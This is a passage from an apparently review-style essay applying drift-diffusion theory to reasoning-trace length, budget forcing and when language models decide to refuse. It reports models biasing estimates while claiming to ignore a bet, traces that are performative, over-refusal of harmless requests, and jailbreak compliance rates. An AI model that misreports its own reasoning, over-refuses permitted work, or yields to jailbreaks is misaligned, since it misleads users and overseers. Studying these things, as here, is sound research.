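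Counting the letters literally accumulates evidence, but only until all 40 have been counted. A perfect counter that stopped after 20 letters and guessed when the count was tied would pick the right one 73% of the time. After all 40, it would be right every time. A second count can correct a mistake in the first, but it goes over the same letters. In the diffusion model, by contrast, another 40 units of time add another 40 units' worth of evidence.

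*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models a task in which new observations arrive only between reasoning traces. One of four buttons turns red 90% of the time, and the other three turn red 50% of the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is biased. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8, and each green divides them by 5. The best strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, and the human players succeeded in about 61%.

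Guiomar and colleagues separated losses caused by trying uninformative buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. In eight models with an adjustable effort setting, more reasoning reduced losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. They also fitted a model of memory in which a player can give too much weight to early results, too much to recent ones, or the same weight to all. Reasoning usually brought the language models closer to weighting all results equally, as it did in the letter task.

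However, the benefit did not increase with the number of tokens. One model, gpt-oss-20b, spent roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens choosing which buttons to try and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer, where reasoning helped more. The second premise therefore holds in a limited form. Reasoning can help a model combine evidence it already has, but the gain depends on what is left to combine, so each token does not add a fixed amount of evidence.

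### When steps share their errors

If the errors in different pieces of evidence are correlated, more pieces help less. When every pair of N pieces has a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent pieces. With a correlation of 0.1, 10 steps are worth about 5 independent ones, 100 steps are worth about 9, and no number of steps is worth more than 10. Suppose the average evidence in each step is 0.2 times the size of its noise. With independent errors, 100 steps give the right answer 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, they give it 73% of the time, and even an endless trace would not reach 74%.

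Errors in a reasoning trace are likely to be correlated, because every token the language model writes becomes part of its input. If the model misreads "shoot the guests" as a threat in its first sentence, later sentences may build on the mistake. In the diffusion model, by contrast, a random push towards one bound has no effect on the pushes that follow. A mistake that persists through a trace acts like a drift that varies from run to run, so accuracy levels off below 100%, as it does in Ratcliff's theory.

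Neither Xue and colleagues nor Guiomar and colleagues measured this correlation, so the third premise remains largely untested. Equal weights aren't enough to establish it, since a model could give every letter the same influence and still repeat a counting error each time it checks. The sampled continuations in an answer-distribution trajectory could help test it. If continuations from the same early cut agree with one another much more often than separate traces on the same question do, the first few sentences are having a lasting effect.

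### What makes a model stop reasoning

If a model stopped when its evidence reached a bound, it would reason for longer when the evidence was weak. Researchers have looked for this by comparing the length of reasoning traces with the time people take on the same problems. The first such study, by de Varda and colleagues in 2025, found that models tended to produce longer traces on problems that took people longer. Across seven kinds of reasoning task, the correlation between trace length and people's average response time ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

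Unlike those tasks, the one in Davidson (2026), *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, has no right answer, and it is closer to a safety decision. Davidson showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The choice is easy when only one post contains a slur, but when both contain the same slur, the judge has to consider something else. When the two posts were equally offensive in this way, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens.

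For single decisions, the correlation between human response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs. Response times are noisy, so averaging should help, but grouping the pairs at random did not raise the correlation. Trace length can therefore identify the kinds of cases people find hard, but it poorly predicts how long a person will take on any one case.

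The match does not appear in every study. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, had 120 people choose the better explanation for the events in short stories. After adjusting for text length, he found correlations between human and model effort of 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, which was not reliably different from DeepSeek-R1's correlation. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, asked people and models to match invented Italian words with real ones by meaning. They found no consistent relation between the number of reasoning tokens and how hard people found each item.

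Critics have raised three objections to the original study. Marin Dujmović argued that a correlation does not show that people and models reason in the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were comparing only how effort is distributed, and that the similarity needs explaining whatever the mechanism. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the argument assumes the correlations are causal. Models may write more about hard problems because their training data paired such problems with long solutions. Davidson responds that reinforcement learning also shapes trace length, and that his posts were all similar in length and unlike the problems used in training. He also assigned the slurs at random, so the difference in difficulty did cause the longer traces, although this could still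 be because models habitually write more about close comparisons. Yueqing Hu objected that the tokens may be a performance, detached from the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can reflect difficulty even if the trace does not faithfully record that computation.

These replies defend the correlation with difficulty, but that correlation is only weak evidence for a bound. A model that works through a list of considerations and stops at the end will also write more when more of them matter. Davidson's results fit this account too. When both posts contained the same slur, summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning more often mentioned the topic, the replies and the number of likes.

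The letter task distinguishes the two accounts better. A model that accumulated evidence up to a bound would stop once one letter was far enough ahead, so its traces should be much shorter when the lead is large relative to the number of letters. Xue and colleagues found that the relative size of the lead had only a weak effect on trace length. Length depended mainly on how many letters there were to count, even though longer sequences had larger differences between the two counts. In this task, the models usually seem to have stopped because they had finished counting.

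Another test is to compare how long right and wrong answers to the same question take. In the simplest diffusion model, with no starting bias and a constant drift, they take equally long on average. This is because every path to the wrong bound has a mirror image that reaches the correct one and is exp(2av/s²) times as likely, however long the path is. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that neither people nor models fit this prediction. The five reasoning models, like people, took longer on harder problems. But on any given problem, the models spent more tokens when they were wrong than when they were right, while people spent less time when they were wrong.

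The theory can fit the models' slower wrong answers if drift varies between runs on the same question, just as mixing easy and hard questions makes longer deliberations wrong more often. If half the runs have the drift of the easy questions in that example and half have the drift of the hard ones, wrong answers take 90 units of time on average and right ones take 67. To fit people's quick errors, the theory needs a different addition, such as a varying starting point. So even where people and models both take longer on harder problems, they may stop for different reasons.

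Changing the effort setting doesn't settle the question either. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss at three effort levels and found that the correlation between trace length and human response times stayed about the same. If higher effort raised the bounds, traces should lengthen more on hard questions than on easy ones. For example, raising the bounds from 5 to 10 multiplies the mean decision time by 2.5 for an easier question with a drift of 0.2, and by 3.8 for a harder one with a drift of 0.05. But hard questions take longest with either pair of bounds, so the correlation could stay much the same whether or not the bounds had moved.

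A more direct test would interrupt the trace at different points and measure how strongly the model favours the answer it would give there. If the trace ends when that preference reaches a fixed bound, the preference should be equally strong whenever the model is about to stop on its own, on easy and hard questions alike, and the model should not write at length after reaching the bound. For refusals, researchers have looked for early decisions by probing the model's internal activity, as described in "When a refusal is decided and whether later reasoning can change it".

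## Length the model chose and length imposed on it

A correlation between the length of a model's reasoning traces and its answers does not show what would happen if someone made the traces longer. Hard questions can produce both long traces and wrong answers even when extra reasoning helps, as in the diffusion model. In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones and chooses how long to reason.

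| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
| Hard questions | 4 of 10 right (40%) | 45 of 90 right (50%) |
| All questions | 85 of 100 right (85%) | 55 of 100 right (55%) |

If all the easy questions are equally easy and all the hard ones equally hard, a long trace raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points on every question. Long traces are still right 30 points less often than short ones, because most of them are on hard questions. The model gets 140 questions right when it chooses the length of each trace. It would get 150 right if it always wrote a long trace, and 130 if it always wrote a short one.

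Comparing traces on the same question removes this problem, but two runs can still differ from their first sentence, and a run that begins with a mistake may take longer and still end in a wrong answer. Wang found that models spent more tokens on wrong answers than on right answers to the same question. This could be true even if extra tokens make a right answer more likely.

### The reverse-inference problem

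Psychologists have had the same difficulty with human response times. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided faster in a cooperation game gave more, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that a fast choice need not be intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option.

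To show this, they repeated the game with three different payoffs. Each player in a group of four had 40 units of money and could keep them or put them in a common pot. Every unit in the pot paid each member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, and 175 people played all three versions. When the payoff was 0.3, the faster half gave 14% of their money and the slower half gave 38%. When it was 0.9, the faster half gave 70% and the slower half gave 58%. An experimenter could therefore have concluded that people are intuitively selfish by running only the 0.3 version, or that they are intuitively generous by running only the 0.9 version.

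In a second experiment, 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. The selfish choices were faster because more of them were easy, and the difference disappeared once Krajbich and colleagues accounted for how strongly each person preferred one division to the other.

The same could happen with refusals. If most requests in a test set are obviously harmful, the model will tend to refuse after short traces and comply after long ones, which might suggest that longer reasoning makes it less likely to refuse. If most requests are obviously harmless, the results would suggest the opposite.

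Krajbich and colleagues limit their criticism to times that people chose, and say it does not settle what time-pressure experiments show. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, 2017) calls chosen time endogenous and imposed time exogenous. Chosen time can reveal something about how a person decides, such as how strong a preference is. To learn how behaviour depends on the time available, the experimenter has to set the time.

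### An early estimate that affects both length and bias

The length a model chooses can easily mislead, as an experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate came out above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In half of the prompts the two causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's median answer when nobody mentioned a bet, so an unaffected model would land on the good side half the time. The researchers scored bias from 0, for a model that ignored the bet, to 1, for one that always landed on the good side. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

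When each model's runs were sorted into five groups by trace length, the longer traces had less bias in most models. Differences between questions did not explain this, since in Claude Opus 4.7 the pattern held on eight of the nine questions. A first estimate on the bad side appears to cause both a longer trace and a less biased answer, so the pattern may not mean that more reasoning made the estimates more objective. Most models reasoned for longer, and revised their estimate more often, when their first estimate fell on the bad side. The first estimate also helped predict the last one, with Claude Opus 4.8 ending on the good side in 92% of runs that started there and in 48% of runs that started on the bad side.

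Two further results make it less likely that longer reasoning removed the bias. In every model, the last estimate in the trace was more biased than the first. In some traces, the model also adjusted its assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while writing that it was ignoring the bet. For closed models, Betley and colleagues measured length from summaries of the traces, so those lengths are approximate.

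The diffusion model can reproduce this pattern without any useful evidence. If the drift is zero, s is 1, and each run stops when its total reaches +5 on the good side or −15 on the bad side, 75% of runs end on the good side. Those runs take 58 units of time on average, while runs that end on the bad side take 125. Among the longest runs, the two outcomes are equally common. Longer runs therefore look less biased, even though the share of all runs leaning towards the good side grows from a half to three quarters as time passes. All of the bias comes from stopping at these bounds, so if an experimenter removed them and stopped every run at the same time, exactly half would be on each side, whatever that time was.

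### Ways of imposing length

The simplest way to shorten a trace is to cut it and make the model reply, often after a cue such as "Final Answer:". In the diffusion model, this is imposed time, and the reply is the answer the process would give if stopped at that point. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 30 competition mathematics problems. The researchers saved traces of up to 32,000 tokens, cut each one every 1,000 tokens and asked for an answer at every cut. Because all the lengths came from the same traces, a harder question or a worse start could not explain a difference between them.

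Nogueira and colleagues also created an artificial bound by stopping a trace once the model gave every token of its answer a probability of at least 99%. With this bound, a 14-billion-parameter model used fewer tokens and solved 46.6% of the problems, compared with 47.7% with the full budget. On average, the model's certainty kept rising after the number of right answers had levelled off. This certainty is therefore not a good stand-in for accumulated evidence, because in the simplest diffusion model more accumulated evidence means a more reliable answer. The researchers suggest that late reasoning mostly reinforces the answer the trace has already reached.

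Cutting also stops the model partway through its reasoning. A model limited to 3,000 tokens might plan differently from one that expects 8,000, so the first 3,000 tokens of a long trace may not match what it would have written under the smaller limit. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared cutting with a gentler method. They trained a small network to predict how much reasoning would remain after each possible next token, then made tokens that led to a timely finish more likely. A 32-billion-parameter model used about 2,900 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME with either method, but it solved 12 of the 30 problems with cutting and 17 with steering. Steering also did better with the other two models and on the other three sets of mathematics problems.

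Interruption may not be the only cause of the difference between the two methods. If the network predicted perfectly, steering would amount to sampling from the traces the model would have finished within the budget anyway. Those could be the traces that started well, in which case steering would bring back some of the selection that imposing a length was meant to remove.

A plain token cap is cruder than either method. Generation stops at the limit, and a run without a final answer usually counts as wrong, whatever the model would have replied. In the diffusion model, this is like ending the trial without asking which side the evidence favours. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, measured how much this matters. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, a small Qwen model ran out of room on 96% of graduate-level science questions. When they ended its reasoning at the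 cap and cued an answer, its accuracy rose by 56.2 percentage points. Most of the apparent cost of reasoning too little was the cost of never answering. (Capped traces are a form of censored data, which "What reasoning length predicts" takes up.)

To extend a trace past its natural stopping point, the experimenter can block the end-of-thinking marker, so that the model has to write something else whenever it is about to stop. In the diffusion model, this removes the bound and leaves the evidence unchanged. It is the purest form of forced continuation because the experimenter adds no words. But the model has to continue from a point where it would normally have finished, and what it writes may not resemble its usual reasoning. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Because a loop adds tokens without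 adding evidence, the token count no longer measures time spent gathering evidence, as the theory requires.

Muennighoff and colleagues usually added the word "Wait" as well. They called the whole procedure *budget forcing*, which cuts traces that are too long and extends traces that are too short. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two versions of the extension. One adds "Wait" a set number of times and lets the model decide how much to write after each, so the model still chooses most of the length. The other keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens.

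"Wait" adds time and also hints that the answer was wrong. A model that has learned to write "wait" before correcting itself is likely to treat the word as a sign that a correction is due. But the experimenter adds it to right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't indicate which ones need correcting. In the diffusion model, the hint pushes the evidence towards the other option. In the earlier example with bounds at 10 and a drift of 0.1, the model is right 88% of the time when it first stops. If "Wait" pushes the evidence back by 8 and the model continues until it reaches a bound again, accuracy rises to 91%. A push of 10 returns the evidence to zero and leaves accuracy at 88%, while a push of 15 takes it past zero and lowers accuracy to 68%. The model reasons for longer in all three cases, and whether that helps depends on the strength of the hint. After a refusal, "Wait" could hint that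 the model should have complied, which matters for the experiments in "When a refusal is decided and whether later reasoning can change it".

A different cue does not remove the problem. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token whose internal representation is trained by reinforcement learning. The token has no dictionary meaning, but training can still make it act as a hint, for instance if prompting the model to check its work earns more reward. The trained token may therefore raise accuracy more than "Wait" does and still be no better at isolating the effect of length.

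An experimenter can also ask for a certain number of sentences, steps or tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues tried limits on tokens and on steps of about 100 tokens each, as well as general requests to think for a short or a long time. A model that follows such a request has the limit from the start, whereas cutting its reasoning off gives no warning. This avoids the interruption but may change which evidence the model gathers. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure take in less information, take it in faster and consider fewer features of their options. Even a false belief that time is short can change what people do. A request for ten sentences might similarly lead a model to treat the question as difficult, and the amount of reasoning in each sentence can still vary. The request may also have little effect, since Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained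 on stated budgets largely ignored them.

Many models offer an effort setting, which seems the natural way to move the bounds. Hu and Wang also checked how much it changed trace length in gpt-oss. On arithmetic, traces at high effort were about as long as traces at low effort, and in most other combinations of model and task the change was small. They conclude that the setting caps the length of reasoning rather than controlling it directly. In the diffusion model, direct control would move the bounds and lengthen nearly every trace, whereas a cap would be a deadline that only the longest traces reach.

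This weakens their other result, that the correlation between trace length and human response times stayed the same at every effort level. Hu and Wang point out that such a result is not very informative if the setting did not change the lengths. Their statistical test was also inconclusive, because the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort had no effect on the correlation as if it had one, and they require a ratio of 3 for even moderate evidence.

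In other models, the effort setting does change behaviour. Betley and colleagues found less bias at higher effort levels. The first estimate cannot explain this, because the experimenter chose the level, so the result is better evidence that reasoning reduces bias than the correlation with length is. But it does not show that the models weighed the evidence more objectively. The example with uneven bounds has no evidence to weigh, yet moving both bounds out by 5, to +10 and −20, lowers the share of runs that end on the good side from 75% to 67%. An effort setting may also change how a model reasons, not just how long.

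### What forced continuation has done

In an early success for budget forcing, Muennighoff and colleagues used it to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15 of 30 problems (50%) to 17 (57%). They had trained the model on only 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. The AIME gain levelled off by the time they had stopped the model from finishing six times. On 500 other mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0%.

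In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) later found mostly the opposite. They tested three sizes of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Whenever a model finished before using its 32,000 tokens, they removed the ending, added "Wait" and had it continue, up to 20 times. They estimated accuracy from 128 responses to each problem, more than in the earlier comparison.

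| Model size | AIME 2024, natural length | AIME 2024, forced | Science questions, natural length | Science questions, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 24.6% | 33.9% | 33.4% |
| 7 billion | 54.4% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| 14 billion | 68.9% | 70.2% | 55.6% | 56.8% |

In the smallest model, the average AIME trace grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, and accuracy fell steadily as forced restarts increased. In one run on a geometry problem, the model found the right answer, confirmed it after each of the first two restarts, then reconsidered steps it had already settled and finished with a wrong answer. This is only one run, but average accuracy also fell in the two smaller models, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

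Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that budget forcing does not suit reasoning models of this kind, but their largest model did slightly better with forcing on three of four benchmarks. They attribute the losses to second-guessing, saying that the word "Wait" leads the model to explore alternatives instead of building on what it had. That matches a push past zero in the diffusion model. Another possible cause is that they cued a final answer when a forced trace used up its budget, possibly while the model was redoing a calculation. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the "Wait" hint, the late interruption and the extra length.

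The same models did better when Aghajohari and colleagues instead extended their reasoning by dividing it into chunks and deleting most of the earlier reasoning at the end of each chunk, so that the model continued from the question and its most recent text. The model still decided when to finish. The 7-billion-parameter model, which they had not trained for this procedure, solved 64.1% of the AIME problems, compared with 54.4% normally and 50.1% with "Wait". Deleting old text changes more than length, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length either. But the result rules out the explanation that this model had nothing to gain from reasoning past its usual limits.

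Training partly determines when a model stops reasoning on its own. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on mathematics with a cap of 4,000 tokens, giving no reward to attempts that were cut off. Afterwards, it used about 5,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem even when allowed 64,000, compared with 27,000 before training. Its accuracy was 34.8 points higher than the original model's with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower with a limit of 64,000.

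If the training had only lowered the bound, making the model continue should recover some of that loss. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the model's answer and added "Wait", up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy did not change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on the science questions and 5.0 on programming problems. They take this as a sign that training changed the reasoning itself rather than just teaching the model to stop early. But the test is weak, because forcing added only about 2,600 tokens and left the traces far shorter than the original model's. The lowered bound could still explain much of the loss if recovering the answers takes another 20,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning.

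### Random assignment from the same prefix

A clean test of length has to hold fixed everything that happened before the length changed. The experimenter would let the model begin a trace on its own, then make many copies of that beginning and randomly assign each one a length. Some copies would have to answer at once, some after 500 more tokens and some after 2,000. All copies share the question, the first estimate and any early mistake, so none of these can explain an average difference between the groups. Every copy should also get the same cue to answer, so that the cue's effect is not mistaken for an effect of length.

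The experimenter has to compare copies by the length they were assigned, even if they did not reach it. If a copy assigned 2,000 tokens stops after 600, moving it to the short group would make the comparison depend partly on the length the model chose. Leaving out copies that never produce an answer would cause the same problem. The experimenter should still report the lengths the model actually reached, as Hu and Wang did, because an experiment can show little about the effect of length if the setting barely changes them.

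Nogueira and colleagues come close to this design by cutting the same trace at many points, but each partial trace has only one continuation. Several continuations would show how much the result depends on chance in the later text. In the giraffe task, the experimenter would copy traces whose first estimate fell on the bad side, make half the copies answer immediately and let the others continue. Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side in 48% of runs with a bad first estimate, and comparing the two halves would show how much of that 48% was due to the later reasoning.

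When the model is made to reason past its natural stopping point, the experimenter must also vary how it is made to continue. Some copies would have the end marker hidden, some would get "Wait", and others would get a phrase suggesting that the answer so far was right. If answers change with the phrase but not with the number of added tokens, the hint in the phrase is responsible. Another group could get "Wait" and then have to answer immediately, so that the model gets the hint but has no time to reason about it.

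## When a refusal is decided and whether later reasoning can change it

Researchers have used parts of this design to study refusals, cutting traces at several points, sampling many answers from each cut, and making models reason past the point where they would normally stop. Much of what they found looks like *early commitment*, meaning that after some early point in the trace, nothing more the model writes changes whether it refuses.

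### What early commitment is not

Early commitment means that a model has settled on a decision about a particular request and no longer responds to evidence. A strong starting point can look similar, but it is the same for every request, and enough evidence can overcome it.

A model may commit early because the evidence quickly reaches a bound. If a request is blatantly harmful, this could happen within a few sentences. In the standard theory, the trace should also end at the bound, so this does not explain why a model would keep writing after it had decided. Self-reinforcement could explain that: if each sentence that favours refusal makes the next one more likely to favour it, the outcome becomes practically fixed without any bound.

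A decision can be predictable before it is made. Suppose half of all requests have a drift of +0.1 and half have a drift of −0.1, with s = 1, no starting lean and bounds at 10. The evidence starts at zero for every request, so the model has not yet decided anything. Someone who knew only the sign of each request's drift would still predict 88% of refusals and 88% of compliances correctly, although the decision takes another 76 units of time on average. Accurate predictions from the start of a trace therefore don't show that the model has committed to a decision. To show that, an experimenter has to change the later reasoning and find that the decision stays the same.

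### A signal at the first token

Ri and colleagues ran the fullest study, testing four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. At their natural length of reasoning, the models behaved very differently. Qwen3-8B fulfilled 86.9% of the harmful requests and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B fulfilled 26.5% and refused 44.9%.

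Ri and colleagues looked for the decision in the model's hidden state at the first token of the trace. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at each token from that token and everything before it. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to predict from those numbers whether the final answer would be a refusal, and tested it only on requests it had not been trained on. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that the model refused than to a randomly chosen one that it fulfilled. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

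The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 when harmful and harmless prompts were scored separately, so its performance did not come only from telling the two sets apart. With a cutoff that turned scores into yes-or-no predictions, its balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliances equally, was 76% to 88%. A second probe, given only the first word of the trace, did little better than chance. Probes at earlier positions did poorly through most of the request and improved sharply near its end, just before the model began to write.

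This is strong evidence that the outcome is predictable, but the best probe is only about as accurate as the imaginary observer above, who knows the kind of request before the model has decided anything. A signal that a probe can read is therefore not necessarily a decision. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) found this difference in Gemma-3-27B, which answered without a reasoning trace. A second model translated Gemma's hidden states into plain language. While Gemma was still reading, the translations included safety concerns about 11 of the 14 harmful requests it later refused, but also about all six it later fulfilled. Refusal appeared reliably in the translations only once Gemma was answering. The sample is small, and the translating model may have added content that wasn't in the hidden states.

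Ri and colleagues' signal is closer to a decision than this one, because it predicts the outcome even among harmful requests. They did not test whether it also causes the outcome, as early signals sometimes do in other tasks. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from the hidden state whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction reversed between 7% and 79% of those choices, depending on the model and the benchmark. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar causal effect on answers to questions. Because the size of the effect varies so much, the refusal signal can't be assumed to determine whether the model refuses.

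### What the rest of the trace does

Ri and colleagues also measured how much the outcome still varied later in the reasoning. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. The *continuation variance* is the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight responses that refuse. It is zero if the eight always agree, and it averages 0.875 if each response is equally likely to refuse or not. In all four models it was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace and fell further after that.

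Because a value of 0.2 is an average, it doesn't show whether the doubt is spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a minority of them. It could mean that every cut leaves a 6% chance of the less likely outcome, or that 77% of cuts settle the outcome completely and the other 23% leave it at 50/50.

Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the course set by the first fifth. A more serious problem with this conclusion is that, as they describe the procedure, the model appears to have answered at the cut without reasoning further. In the diffusion model, fixing the trace up to a cut also fixes the evidence at that point, and the answer depends only on whether the evidence is above zero. All eight responses would agree at every cut, even if the evidence later changed sign several times. Ordinary accumulation therefore also predicts low continuation variance. A test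 of commitment has to compare different cuts of the same trace or let the model resume its reasoning.

Their sentence-level analysis does compare cuts of the same trace. They took four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained an apparent change of mind, such as when a model first reads "shoot the guests" as a threat and then notices the mention of a lens. The researchers cut the trace before and after each change and sampled 100 final responses from each point.

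Between 71% and 92% of the apparent changes of mind had no statistically significant effect on the response. About three quarters of them happened when at least 95% of responses already agreed. Of the changes that had an effect, 87% to 98% moved the response in the direction the text suggested, so the models' own reasoning sometimes changes a refusal.

The share of changes of mind that had no effect is probably somewhat overestimated. The three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a change of mind that is only a labelling error will have no effect on the answer. With 100 responses on each side, the usual test also can't detect a shift from 50% smaller than about 14 percentage points. But neither problem explains why so many of the changes occurred when the responses were already nearly unanimous. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar on reasoning benchmarks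 in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They compared the answer they could read from hidden states with the answer the trace had stated so far, and 58% of the mismatches they detected came after the internal answer had stabilised.

Models do not always settle on an answer early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence on mathematics, logic and science questions. GPT-OSS-20B settled on its final answer only after 43% to 68% of the trace. These figures are higher than they would be for all questions, because the researchers left out those the model could answer correctly without reasoning. To test whether the model had committed to its answer, they also altered the text. On competition mathematics, changing a fifth of the numbers written after the settling point left the answer unchanged 95% of the time, compared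 with 61% for numbers written before it. Changing half of the later numbers left it unchanged only 72% of the time, so a settled answer could still be overturned.

For refusals, safety methods that insert text into the reasoning trace come closest to such a test. One of these, SafeRemind, from Ri and colleagues, adds "Wait, let me think again" and a question about possible harm. It does this up to three times per trace, at points where the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word.

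| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | With reminders | Harmless requests refused | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 32.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 21.3% | 44.9% | 49.2% |

In Olmo and Phi, the reminders changed the decision on a large share of requests. Whatever the probe reads at the first token of those models, it is not a commitment. The other two models changed much less, which fits commitment better. But in Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, GPT-OSS-20B's decisions could also go either way when the experimenter supplied reasoning that argued for the opposite one, although he tried this on only seven harmless and ten harmful requests. Both experiments put someone else's words into the trace.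 They show that reasoning *can* change these decisions, whereas the sentence analysis shows that the models' own reasoning seldom does. (The reminders raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, which is a matter for "More caution or better judgement".)

### Shorter, longer and no reasoning

Ri and colleagues also sampled 32 responses per prompt with reasoning and 32 with reasoning switched off, then compared the majority decisions. The decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where decisions changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi mostly moved towards complying with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusing both.

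Thinking budgets below the natural length gave similar results. As the researchers let the models use more of the trace before answering, most tended to comply more, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more. To extend reasoning past the natural stopping point, the researchers blocked the end-of-thinking marker without adding "Wait", so the models received no hint that their first decision was wrong. The rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal changed little with the extra reasoning.

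A drift towards compliance best explains the three models that became more compliant. A starting lean towards refusal that wears off could also explain the rise in compliance, but refusals of harmful requests should then eventually recover, and Ri and colleagues report no such recovery. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, and Qwen3-8B fulfilled nearly nine in ten of the whole set. For that model, the evidence in most of these prompts apparently wrongly favoured compliance, so more time would lead to more compliance. GPT-OSS-20B fits the opposite case, in which every drift is shifted so far towards refusal that longer reasoning makes the model more likely to refuse even some harmless requests.

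The averages stay flat past the natural stopping point, as the theory predicts if the evidence has reached a bound and accumulation has ended. They would also stay flat if equal numbers of requests changed in each direction, or if the models had nothing new to write and repeated themselves. Counting the requests whose majority decision changed after forced continuation would help distinguish these explanations, because an absorbing bound predicts no changes beyond sampling noise.

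### When the opening sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the trace does cause refusals, which seems to contradict Ri and colleagues. They had each of four models write five traces for each of 2,446 prompts, then sampled five answers from every complete trace. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If a model decided whether to refuse before it started reasoning, the choice of trace would not matter, and answers from one trace would vary as much as answers from different traces. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

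| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop would occur even if the trace had no effect, because five answers show less spread on average than 25. If a model complied a tenth of the time regardless of its trace, the figure would fall from about 0.28 to about 0.17. The smaller sample cannot account for the drop in GPT-OSS-20B, though. On some prompts, every answer from one trace was a refusal while every answer from another was full compliance.

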